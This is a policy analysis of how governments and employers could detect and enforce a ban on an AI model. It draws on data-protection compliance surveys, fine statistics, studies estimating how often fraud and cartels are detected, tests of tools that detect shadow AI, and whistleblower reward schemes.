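Outsiders can see how a firm uses cookies, but the firm's own privacy staff are best placed to know whether it follows the rest of data-protection law, such as the rules on how long it keeps records and whom it shares them with. For its *DPO survey* (2024), the group noyb, which brings privacy complaints across Europe, questioned more than 1,000 of these staff. It reports that 74% thought an inspector visiting an average company would find "relevant violations".

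The 74% figure reflects respondents' opinions about other firms, not the share of firms that break the law. If every respondent believed that 60% of companies were in breach, all of them could truthfully say that the average company was. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because privacy officers who feel ignored at work have more reason than contented ones to answer a campaign group's questionnaire. Respondents trained to spot violations may also count lapses that a court would overlook. On the other hand, companies that employ a privacy officer are probably more careful than those that don't. The first two biases seem stronger, so the figure is more likely to overstate serious breaches than to understate them.

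But about 59% of the same people believed that most companies "mostly" comply with the law's core rules. The two answers are compatible, because a firm can meet nearly all of its duties and still be in breach, as most firms did under the payment-card standard. Max Schrems, noyb's honorary chairman, says a figure like 74% would be unimaginable for tax or fire-safety law, but the card data suggest it is fairly ordinary for any long list of technical duties.

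The answers about pressure at work are harder to dismiss because respondents were describing their own experience. Sales and marketing staff had pressed 46% of respondents to limit compliance, and senior managers had pressed 32%. Getting compliant products from suppliers outside Europe was difficult for 51%. An employer that bans a useful AI model can expect similar arguments between the compliance department and staff with sales targets.

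noyb also reports that companies failed to answer more than 90% of its own requests for personal data fully and on time. Those companies are not a random sample, since a campaign group has reason to write to firms it already suspects. Even so, the result suggests that firms do worse at duties that take staff time for each request than at duties they can discharge once with a piece of software.

### How rarely a case ends in a fine

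In the survey, 67.4% of privacy officers thought a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. By contrast, 46% said guidelines from the board of European regulators had no influence.

Fines are rare. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates from official statistics that 1.3% of the cases before Europe's data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The rate ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands. In Spain, people made 15,128 complaints in 2022, and the authority issued 378 fines.

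The share of proven violations that lead to a fine must be higher than 1.3%, because many complaints are trivial or mistaken and others end with the company fixing the problem. But most violations never become a case, so the chance that any given violation leads to a fine is probably lower than 1.3%.

The fine rate is also a poor predictor of which countries' firms obey. An average of 14% of consent notices passed the test by Nouwens and colleagues in the five countries with the highest fine rates, compared with 16% in the six with the lowest. France fined companies in only 0.10% of cases, but Dimova and colleagues count €645 million in French cookie fines, including two prominent ones against Google and Facebook. Bulgaria fined companies in 4.19% of cases, but only 4% of its notices complied. A few large, well-publicised fines may deter more than many small ones. The comparison is imperfect,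 though, because the fine rates cover all data-protection law and the notices concern only cookies.

noyb contrasts Spain's 378 fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that the country issued in the same year. The comparison is a little unfair, because cameras catch speeding drivers automatically and a privacy complaint usually needs someone to investigate it. It does help to explain the British campaign, in which the ICO had found something close to a speed camera for websites. The same regulator has been far less impressive where it lacks one. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics were threatening to sue the ICO for ignoring thousands of complaints.

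### Suppliers' default settings

Nouwens and colleagues found that outside suppliers provided at least 67% of websites' consent notices, and that three companies, Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust, accounted for more than a third of those. These notices come with default settings, which site owners can change but often leave alone. Compliance rates vary greatly between suppliers.

| Supplier | Notices found | Minimally compliant |
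|---|---|---|
| Shopify | 1,431 | 65% |
| OneTrust | 9,101 | 41% |
| Usercentrics | 19,549 | 17% |
| CookieYes | 14,102 | 8% |
| Osano | 8,037 | 4% |

Shopify's customers are unlikely to be sixteen times as law-abiding as Osano's. Many of them probably never thought about the question and accepted whatever their supplier had decided. Some suppliers have little reason to favour compliance, because they compete to deliver the visitor consent their customers want.

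Nouwens and colleagues found that the choice of supplier explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance, far more than guidance or fines did. That figure may be too high, because the analysis appears to include all 270,369 sites that the team tried to load, even those with no notice. If those sites counted as noncompliant and as having no supplier, part of the apparent effect of suppliers only reflects whether a site had a notice. Careful firms may also choose better suppliers. But neither problem is likely to account for a gap as wide as the one between 4% and 65%.

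Dimova and colleagues are more sceptical about suppliers' influence. They found similar improvements on sites with and without a supplier, and no major supplier ever moved all its customers to a compliant notice, so they concluded that site owners had driven the change. In 2021, for example, noyb complained to 500 sites that used OneTrust, and 42% had fixed their notices by August. But those complaints went to the owners, and regulators had usually dealt with owners too, so the history up to 2024 provides little evidence of what suppliers do when a regulator approaches them directly.

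The ICO approached the suppliers, and it reports that those serving nearly 80% of Britain's top 500 sites then made significant changes so that their notices would comply by default. Some of the 564 sites that became compliant may have done so because a supplier updated its software, without the owner making any decision.

By a rough calculation, if CookieYes and Usercentrics had made all their notices compliant and no customer had changed the settings back, the share of compliant notices across the 31 European countries in the 2024 data would have risen from 15% to 32%.

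Suppliers could have the same power over compliance with a ban on an AI model. If a large cloud platform removed the model from its catalogue, thousands of customers would stop using that copy without having to read the rule. If a popular office program had the model built in, all its customers could be in breach on the same day. Forecasters who treat firms' choices as independent would therefore underestimate the chance that compliance ends up far from the average.

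## How violations are detected, and how many are missed

The number of violations that authorities catch is always lower than the number that firms commit, usually by an unknown amount. Correcting for this takes one division:

true noncompliance rate = rate of violations caught ÷ detection probability

Suppose 2% of all firms are caught using a banned model. The share actually using it is 4% if the regulator catches half of the users, and 20% if it catches one in ten. The regulator knows how many firms it has caught, but researchers have had to estimate the probability of detection indirectly.

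### Arthur Andersen's former clients

One way to estimate the detection probability is to find a group of firms that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than the rest. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies in 2001, when the Enron scandal broke. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar fraud at these companies.

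The study works in four steps:

1. It takes listed US companies with more than $750 million in assets: 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other firms.
2. It counts only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so its clients had no reason to behave better beforehand.
3. It assumes that the two groups had been equally likely to commit fraud, and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients.
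4. It divides the rate of exposed fraud at the other firms by the rate at Andersen's clients. The underlying fraud rate cancels out, which leaves the normal detection probability.

Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct. The numbers of firms below follow from the totals and ratios they report.

| Misconduct that came to light | Andersen clients (of 353) | Other firms (of 2,404) | Implied detection probability |
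|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 13 | 46 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate is 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the top two rows because new auditors were better able to find false accounts than, for example, secret price-fixing.

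In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives a true rate of about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 14%. The detected cases are allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

The 10% figure also mixes two kinds of evidence, since the 3.4% comes from class actions and the 33% detection probability comes from accounting misconduct. Using the 47% detection probability for class actions would put the true rate at about 7%. Dyck and colleagues argue that 47% is too high because the extra scrutiny missed many frauds that had little to do with accounting. That is plausible, but the 10% figure then depends on securities fraud being about as hard to detect as accounting misconduct.

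### Why a third is probably too high

The new auditors surely missed some fraud. If they and everyone else exposed only 80% of the fraud at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection probability would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%, and nearly 13% of large companies would be committing securities fraud. Enron also made investors and regulators more suspicious of other companies, so the study's "normal" detection rate was probably higher than usual. For both reasons, 33% is an upper bound on detection and 10% is a lower bound on fraud.

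That reasoning fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, because more of their frauds would have surfaced anyway and the study would understate normal detection. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. The gap disappeared for corrected accounts and SEC cases. For class actions the ratio was still 0.63, but there were too few cases to distinguish it from 1.

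The later comparison also suggests that the scrutiny did more than bring forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If it had only done that, Andersen's former clients should have had unusually few new cases after 2003, and they did not.

The detection probability based on auditor-exposed frauds is less reliable because there are few such frauds. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 29% to 59%. The probability based on corrected accounts stays between 30% and 40% whichever industry or region is left out, so the estimate of a third rests mainly on corrected accounts. Other methods can give very different answers. In one model that Dyck and colleagues cite, an estimated 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of this manipulation comes to light.

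### Cartels and tax evasion

Researchers have also estimated how often authorities catch cartels, which are secret agreements between competitors to keep prices high. They usually start from how long known cartels lasted, because shorter lifetimes probably mean that authorities catch cartels faster. In the simplest version, they estimate the annual chance of detection as one divided by the average lifetime in years.

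*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) introduced this method with American cases. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applied it to Spain and reviewed a similar estimate for the European Union. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) gives the newest estimate, for Peru.

| Cartels studied | Estimated chance of detection per year |
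|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1988 | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | about 13% |
| Spain, 2011–2018 | 10.7% |
| Peru, since 1992 | 18–31% |

An annual chance of being caught accumulates over the years, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate that a third of frauds come to light. At 13% a year, a cartel that would otherwise last six years has a 57% chance of being caught at some point (1 − 0.87^6).

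The cartel estimates are upper limits too. As García-Verdugo and colleagues explain, the data include only cartels that authorities eventually caught, and the model counts the end of every cartel as a detection, although some fall apart on their own. Another study they review estimates that an American cartel formed between 1960 and 1985 had a 17% chance each year of ending through either detection or collapse, so the chance of detection alone must have been lower.

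Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a different method, taken from ecology. Biologists estimate how likely they are to trap an animal by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and seeing how many they catch again. Ormosi applied this to companies the European Commission had caught in more than one cartel, and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. This is again an upper limit, because companies that have never been caught are presumably harder to catch. The method also needs many repeat offenders, so it would be no use in the early years of an AI ban.

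Random audits avoid part of this problem because they also reach taxpayers the authority doesn't suspect. But an auditor can examine the right person and still miss the evasion. Guyton, Langetieg and Reck estimate that the richest 1% of Americans fail to report more than 20% of their income, and that 6 percentage points of this is sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect. Some of it passes through private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. According to Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution*, auditors who came across such income audited the business itself in less than 5% of cases. Random inspections for a banned AI model could miss violations in the same way if inspectors checked firms' office laptops but not their servers.

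None of these offences closely resembles using a banned model. Fraud costs investors money and cartels overcharge customers, so somebody outside the firm has a reason to complain. A firm that uses a banned model to summarise its own documents may harm nobody who would notice. A detection probability of a third is probably too high for that kind of use, though it could be too low if the model is hosted, because another company keeps records of the use.

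### Records of a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can search its accounts for banned customers, although resellers and subsidiaries can hide the real user. The provider may also be unwilling to help. If a government bans a foreign company's model, that company holds the best records abroad and has a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

Payment records are easier for a domestic regulator to get, since a subscription leaves an invoice or a card statement. But much AI use at work is free. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a global survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools. A bill from a large cloud platform may also cover dozens of services and leave the accounts department unsure which model staff used.

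An employer can also monitor its network to see which services staff connect to. This works best for well-known chatbots. Microsoft's monitoring service recognises more than 31,000 applications, but by design it can't discover applications outside its catalogue. Network monitoring also misses a laptop outside the company's network unless the employer has installed software on it that reports back.

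A ban on one particular model is harder to monitor than a ban on all AI. Companies called aggregators sell access to hundreds of models through a single service, and an employer's network log shows only a connection to the aggregator. An employee could switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one and the log would look the same, though the aggregator would know which model it had supplied.

Researchers can sometimes identify a model from the size and timing of its encrypted messages. Canale and Soulis report 97.7% balanced accuracy for this method on a benchmark. If only one connection in a thousand went to the banned model, and the test was as likely to miss a banned connection as to flag a permitted one, it would still produce more than 20 false alarms for every correct detection. An employer would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

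Organisations seem to know that they miss many violations. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Managers at 26 of them described unapproved AI use as common, and some of the users were administrators with special access to the organisation's systems. One interviewee said that many people worked from home or on site, where they could use their own devices.

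The remaining organisation had seen no unapproved use and credited its early decision to block all unapproved AI tools. The block may have worked, but the organisation would probably also have seen nothing if its employees had switched to their own phones. Canale and Soulis report a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in their organisations. The vendor sells AI-discovery software, so its estimate deserves some suspicion.

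### A test on one researcher's laptop

Monitoring a device can show more than monitoring the network, because it can identify the program that opened a connection. Canale and Soulis built a free program, Agent Detector, that monitors a device for AI agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions on a computer, such as running commands or editing files. They published the results of a test in November 2026.

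Agent Detector compares several kinds of evidence on a Windows machine. It checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service and also running commands, then looks at what is installed, how it is set up and what has run recently. Its catalogue contains 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It doesn't read prompts or files, and it doesn't block anything. When it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice they must acknowledge.

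The test used 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, each run five times on one laptop. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same script as an agent in the same way but connected to an ordinary online service instead of an AI model. Canale and Soulis compared their detector with three simpler rules, and counted a program as detected if a method flagged it in most of its runs.

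| Detection method | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless programs flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the program's name | 0 | 0 |
| Looks for a script that is online and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Looks for any program that is online and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The rule based on names failed because all the agents were home-made scripts. The two rules based on behaviour flagged every twin, because a twin behaves exactly like an agent. They also flagged the routine installation of a software package. An employer that relied on behaviour alone would keep wrongly accusing its programmers over ordinary work.

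Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it finds agents. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test. The test included only 12 agents, so the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, even for agents like these. The detector found two of the 12 in only three runs out of five. It also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas in normal use it would scan once an hour.

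Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector recognises them from the computer's temporary list of recently visited domain names. In the test, the relevant entries expired within five minutes, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, so the detector can recognise connections to its models without the list.

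Even with those reserved addresses, a single scan can easily miss an agent that connects only now and then. In a separate experiment, 15 of 40 scans at random moments (38%) found such an agent. But if the agent were in use all day and eight hourly scans each had an independent 38% chance of finding it, the chance of at least one success would be about 98%. At 23% per scan, the lower end of the study's interval, that chance would be 88%.

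More scans don't help the detector find agents it can't recognise. It missed one that used an unlisted service and another that ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. Canale and Soulis designed it for employees who aren't trying to hide, and they accept that a determined user who controls the machine can evade it. They have not yet tried it across a real company, so nobody knows how many unapproved agents it would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

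### Why a model run in-house leaves fewer traces

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computer needs no customer account or subscription and sends no traffic to an outside AI service. The download leaves a trace at first, but the firm may have downloaded the model long before the ban, when doing so was legal.

Some evidence remains inside the firm. The model's files take up disk space, a program has to load them, and a large model needs expensive hardware. In the laptop test, Agent Detector found an imitation of a local model because the imitation used the same network port as a popular program for running such models. Agent Detector recognises local models only by a few such signs, and the test did not cover company servers.

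The greater difficulty for a government is that the firm controls all this evidence. Monitoring software helps an employer catch staff who use a banned model, but it does little to expose an employer that has decided to keep the model, because the IT department running it would also receive the alerts.

An outside audit can change that only if the auditor looks beyond the paperwork. A firm's list of approved software can be accurate and still omit software that employees use without approval. The payment-card assessments suggest that even honest firms would struggle to produce a complete list, since more than a quarter of the firms assessed had no proper inventory of the systems that handled card data. To find a hidden model, an auditor would have to search servers for its files and compare the firm's computing hardware with the work the firm claims to do. Few firms would be audited this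 thoroughly, so detection would depend heavily on reports from employees who know about the model.

### What outsiders can learn from a product

A firm has less control over the evidence once it sells something. The British regulator could easily check a thousand websites because any visitor could see their cookies. A physical product can also reveal how it was made, as did the chips that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made for Huawei.

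*A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes how TechInsights, an independent research firm, examined one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips and found that TSMC appeared to have made it. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the violation to the US authorities. By then, millions of chips had gone to China. TSMC had reportedly made enough for Huawei to build more than a million of its Ascend 910C processors. In 2025, TSMC faced a possible penalty of more than $1 billion.

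Neither the US export agency nor the companies that sell chips can always tell who ends up owning them. When Grunewald was writing, the agency had one officer investigating violations across Southeast Asia and Australasia. The laboratory partly made up for this weakness because it could obtain a finished chip without anyone's cooperation. But it could do so only after the chip had been made and sold, so a high chance of eventual detection did not prevent the violation or limit its size.

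A company that builds a banned model into a product takes a similar risk. Outside testers could put the same questions to the product and the suspected model, then check whether they give similar answers and make the same unusual mistakes. A close match would be grounds for an investigation but not proof, since developers often adapt one model from another, and further training can change how a model answers.

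Outsiders have much less to examine in ordinary office work. After a lawyer edits a contract that a chatbot drafted, the text may no longer contain any reliable sign of which model produced it, or even that a model was involved. The same is true of code that programmers have reviewed and rewritten.

The cases that authorities catch can be a misleading guide to the ones they miss, because detection differs so much between these kinds of use. Suppose 100 firms use a banned model, 80 through a hosted service and 20 on their own servers. If the authorities catch half of the first group but only 5% of the second, they will find 40 firms using the hosted service and one running its own copy. In-house use then makes up about 2% of known cases but 20% of all violations. If the authorities assume they catch half of all violators, they will estimate that 82 firms used the model and only two ran it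 themselves.

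## Who reports a firm from the inside

When a firm keeps a banned model on its own servers, the people who installed it know it is there, and any of them could report the firm. The chance of a report depends on how many people know and what they would gain or lose by talking.

### Who exposed large frauds

Much of the evidence on informants comes from studies of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined who had exposed alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 investor lawsuits and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those settled for less than $3 million, which left 216 cases.

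"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" draws on roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who started the events that exposed the fraud. Sometimes it was not the person the press called the whistleblower. The paper credits the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
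|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

These figures appear to be shares of the frauds that someone other than management revealed. Short sellers and a few others account for the rest. Employees exposed more than twice as many frauds as the SEC, probably because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while an SEC official has to look for it. Employees' true share may be higher, since Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the other people or organizations that revealed frauds.

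Even so, employees expose only a small part of all fraud. If a third of large frauds come to light, as the same economists later estimated, and employees expose 17% of those, they expose about 6% of all large frauds.

### What informants gain and lose

Money seems to make a large difference to whether employees report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can sue on its behalf (a qui tam suit) and keep 15–30% of what it recovers. Such suits are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study and 14% of those in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other differences between industries.

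The comparison rests on few cases. If the overall share is 17%, healthcare supplied only about a ninth of the sample, so the 41% probably represents around ten employees or fewer. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to see, because a billing clerk can tell that a patient never had the operation on the invoice. Rewards plausibly increase reporting, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that any reward would triple the number of reports.

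Employees who won qui tam suits received $46.7 million on average. Other informants generally did badly. Among employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Several told journalists, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." In 45% of the cases the employee stayed anonymous. These figures probably understate the risk, because the sample leaves out the people with the most to fear, who never came forward.

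In 2002, after Enron, Congress introduced legal protection against retaliation for employees who speak up, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had changed employees' behaviour. A new standard that year gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of cases rose from 6% to 24%. A government might therefore learn more about banned models by making auditors look for them than by promising to protect employees who report them.

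Many informants are also loyal enough to complain to their employer first. According to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, three-quarters of the whistleblowers in the SEC's reward programme in 2021 had complained internally before they went to the agency. A firm that responds to an internal complaint by deleting the banned model has started to comply, but the regulator will probably never hear about it. The reports that regulators receive are therefore disproportionately about firms that ignored a warning.

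### Rewards from the SEC and BSA

The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in a case if it imposes more than $1 million in sanctions. Grunewald describes how three insiders at Merrill Lynch reported that the firm was misusing customers' money and shared $83 million, about a fifth of the firm's $415 million settlement.

The SEC's payments to whistleblowers have fallen sharply since 2023, according to yearly figures in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026). The SEC's fiscal year ends in September.

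| Fiscal year | Total awards | People | Mean award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026, to 10 August | $88 million | 25 | $3.5 million |

The 2026 row leaves out two awards of undisclosed size. Contrary to what Wang's title suggests, the mean award rose that year, because three people received nearly 90% of the money. But the typical award was small, with 14 of the 25 people receiving less than $500,000.

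Most informants receive nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. That leaves about 15,000, or about 300 for each of the year's 48 awards. This ratio is only a rough guide to the odds, since many awards were for tips from earlier years and an insider with documents has a much better chance than an outsider with only a suspicion. But a cautious employee may well keep quiet if a large award is unlikely and losing their job is likely.

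BSA has advertised rewards of up to $1 million in the United States for reports of software piracy, with the amount depending on what the firm pays to settle. The SEC pays informants 10–30% of the penalty, but only if the penalty exceeds $1 million. Both schemes therefore offer little to somebody who reports a minor violation. If a firm paid a $200,000 fine for keeping a banned AI model, an informant would receive nothing under the SEC's rules. Even without the minimum, the reward would be $20,000 to $60,000, which is probably less than a year's salary for the administrator who took the risk.

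### How the number of people who know affects the risk

Suppose n people know about a violation, and each has the same chance, q, of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Over several years, the exponent becomes n multiplied by the number of years.

| People who know | q = 1%, one year | q = 1%, three years | q = 0.1%, three years |
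|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 45.3% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 77.9% | 13.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 99.8% | 45.1% |

A secret that 50 people share looks very fragile if q is 1%, but fairly safe if q is 0.1%. The fraud evidence gives a rough idea of which is closer. If employees expose about 6% of large frauds, and a typical fraud lasts two years with 20 people aware of it, then q is about 0.15% a year, or about 0.6% if only five people know. The number of people and the duration are guesses, and some employees would have reported a fraud if somebody else had not exposed it first. Still, 1% looks high for somebody with no prospect of a reward.

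The number of people who know also grows with time. If a team of ten replaces two of its members every year, 20 people will have known about the model after five years. Half of them will no longer work there, so the firm can't fire them for talking, and some may have left on bad terms.

### Why colleagues do not decide independently

People who work together tend to have the same reasons for staying silent. If the whole team helped install the banned model, anyone who reported it would have to admit taking part. If the model makes everyone's job easier, nobody wants to lose it.

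For example, suppose that in 80% of firms everybody benefits from the model and nobody would report it, while in the other 20% each person has a 5% chance of reporting it in a year. The average chance per person is still 1%. With five people who know about the model, the chance of a report is 4.5%, almost the same as if each person's decision were independent. With 50 people it is 18.5%, less than half the 39.5% in the table. It can never exceed 20%, however many people know, because 80% of firms have no potential informant.

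Small teams are also safer for the firm because anonymous reporting protects their members less. An employee who is one of 200 people with the same information is hard to identify, but a manager who has told only four people can easily guess who talked. So q is probably lower in a small team, which would mean the formula overstates the risk to the firm. In a very large group, q may also fall if each person assumes that somebody else will report the problem.

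Rewards can give people who took part in wrongdoing good reason to report it first if they expect a colleague to report. The SEC pays only for original information, so the second person to describe the same fraud may get nothing. It can pay people who took part in the wrongdoing, though usually less. In 2025 it reduced four awards because the informant had participated in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because the informant had waited too long.

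### Who would report a banned AI model

The number of people who know that a firm uses a banned model can be much smaller than the number who use it. When staff use a forbidden chatbot, every user knows which one it is. But a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can put it behind an internal assistant with a different name. Thousands of employees might then use the model while only the few administrators who maintain it, and perhaps the manager who approved the hardware, know what it is. For that firm, n could be five. If a supplier has built the model into its product without telling customers, n is zero at the customer firm.

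The administrators would have little to gain from reporting. For many employees in the fraud study, an important benefit of speaking up was avoiding legal liability themselves. Administrators would have no such motive if the ban punished only the firm. Making them personally liable might give them one, but it would also frighten those who had already helped to install the model, unless the government promised leniency to anyone who came forward.

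Employees' opinion of the ban also affects whether they report violations. Fraud has victims, and an employee who exposes it can expect some public sympathy. An engineer who believes that a ban on Chinese models mainly protects American AI companies from cheaper competition is unlikely to risk a career over it. Staff at a defence contractor might see the same ban differently if they thought the model could leak military data. Employees would then be most willing to report where the ban had a clear security purpose, and least willing at ordinary firms that used the model to save money.

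Employees can also report a colleague to their employer. Unapproved AI use was common at nearly all the Australian organisations where researchers interviewed managers, so it is unlikely that many employees there were reporting it and getting it stopped. Employees who use a forbidden chatbot themselves have a reason not to report colleagues who do the same.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Congress is considering an SEC-style reward for people who report violations of export controls. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let the Commerce Department pay informants 10–30% of the fines it collects as a result of their information. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, and it then went to the House. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no action after 21 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the House version by 43 votes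 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

Under the Senate's text, a report would lead to an award in these steps:

1. An informant of any nationality submits original information, through a website or anonymously.
2. Within 60 days, the department decides whether the report is credible, and opens a formal investigation if it is.
3. The department updates the informant at least every 90 days.
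4. If the information leads to a fine and the department collects it, the informant may receive an award, but might have to reveal their identity to get it.

The potential rewards are large because the department can fine a company up to twice the value of a transaction. An illegal shipment worth $10 million could bring a $20 million fine and an award of $2 million to $6 million. Fines that large are unusual, though. According to IAPS, the median yearly total of all export penalties since 2011 is $29 million, so if informants had reported every case in a typical year, they would have shared about $3 million to $9 million.

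Descriptions of the bill differ because its text has changed. IAPS and FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) describe versions that offered awards only where penalties exceeded $1 million, but the Senate's text has no such minimum. Under the Senate's version, the department "may" pay an award, whereas the SEC has to pay anyone who qualifies. An employee deciding whether to risk a career would probably prefer the SEC's terms.

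Some of the people best placed to notice a violation could generally claim an award only 120 days after telling the company. This would apply to informants who learned about the violation through certain compliance or audit roles, unless the company was obstructing an investigation or they needed to prevent serious financial harm. There may also be few such people. Nvidia's trade compliance team has about three dozen members in a workforce of 42,000, according to a New York Times investigation that Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026) summarises.

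The bill covers export violations, so it would not reward an employee who reported an American firm for using a forbidden Chinese model in the United States. An employee of a federal contractor could try a qui tam suit if the contractor falsely certified that it had removed the model and went on billing the government. The future of those suits is uncertain, because a federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024 and the case went to appeal.

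### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

The Senate's bill would also forbid employers from punishing informants. An employee who lost a job for reporting a violation could sue for the job back, double the lost pay, and legal costs. This is more than ordinary compensation, but the employee would have to go to court to get it.

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, protects only people inside companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

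European law protects whistleblowers in more workplaces. A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in fields such as data protection and product safety, and the AI Act extends that protection to workers who report breaches of its own rules. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive might not cover a ban imposed by a single European country, and it generally would not cover an employer's private policy on chatbots.

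Neither the Californian nor the European law offers a reward for reporting. The American protections of 2002 changed employees' behaviour little, so these laws probably won't produce many reports.

### Objections to paying informants

Critics worry that large rewards encourage false or exaggerated reports. Reward schemes try to prevent this by making informants swear that their information is true. Dyck and colleagues also point to healthcare, where rewards do not seem to have led to too many frivolous suits. The volume of tips is harder to control. If two people can send the SEC 12,000 tips in a year, a few people could overwhelm the much smaller agency that enforces export controls, which would have 60 days to judge each report. The Senate's bill would let the agency ban people who repeatedly send reports that are not credible.

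Informants might also stage a violation in order to report it. Grunewald replies that conspirators would lose money, because the fine is always larger than the award, and knows of no case of an employee trapping an employer this way under a similar scheme. That is reassuring about chips, since illegally exporting a server takes money and accomplices, but planting a banned model is much easier. An employee could download one onto a company server in an afternoon and report it the next day, so investigators would need to check who installed the model and whether anyone had used it.

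Three-quarters of the informants tried internal channels first, which suggests that most employees raise problems at work before going to the government, even when a reward is available. This weakens companies' objection that employees would go straight to the government. The SEC encourages internal reporting by sometimes paying more to informants who have used their employer's reporting system.

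The objection Grunewald takes most seriously is that many export violators are small resellers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where the US government may struggle to collect a fine. If it collects nothing, the informant is paid nothing. This has happened even at the SEC, which approved an award in 2025 for an informant who had greatly helped an investigation, but paid out nothing because it had not collected any money. Grunewald replies that many of the companies involved, including the large server makers, do have assets in the United States.

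Some people report smugglers without any reward. In early 2025, after an anonymous tip, Singapore arrested three men in a case involving $390 million worth of AI servers. IAPS sees this as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward, although the tip could equally have come from a competitor.

An agency that cannot investigate the reports it already has would also gain little from receiving more. IAPS argues that insiders provide better evidence than other sources, which saves investigators time, and that the agency's budget is growing. Under the Senate's bill, once the agency has paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the remaining fines on enforcement. IAPS opposes this because an agency that keeps part of the fines has a reason to seek larger ones than the violations deserve. The bill limits that incentive by sending any money left at the end of each year to the Treasury.

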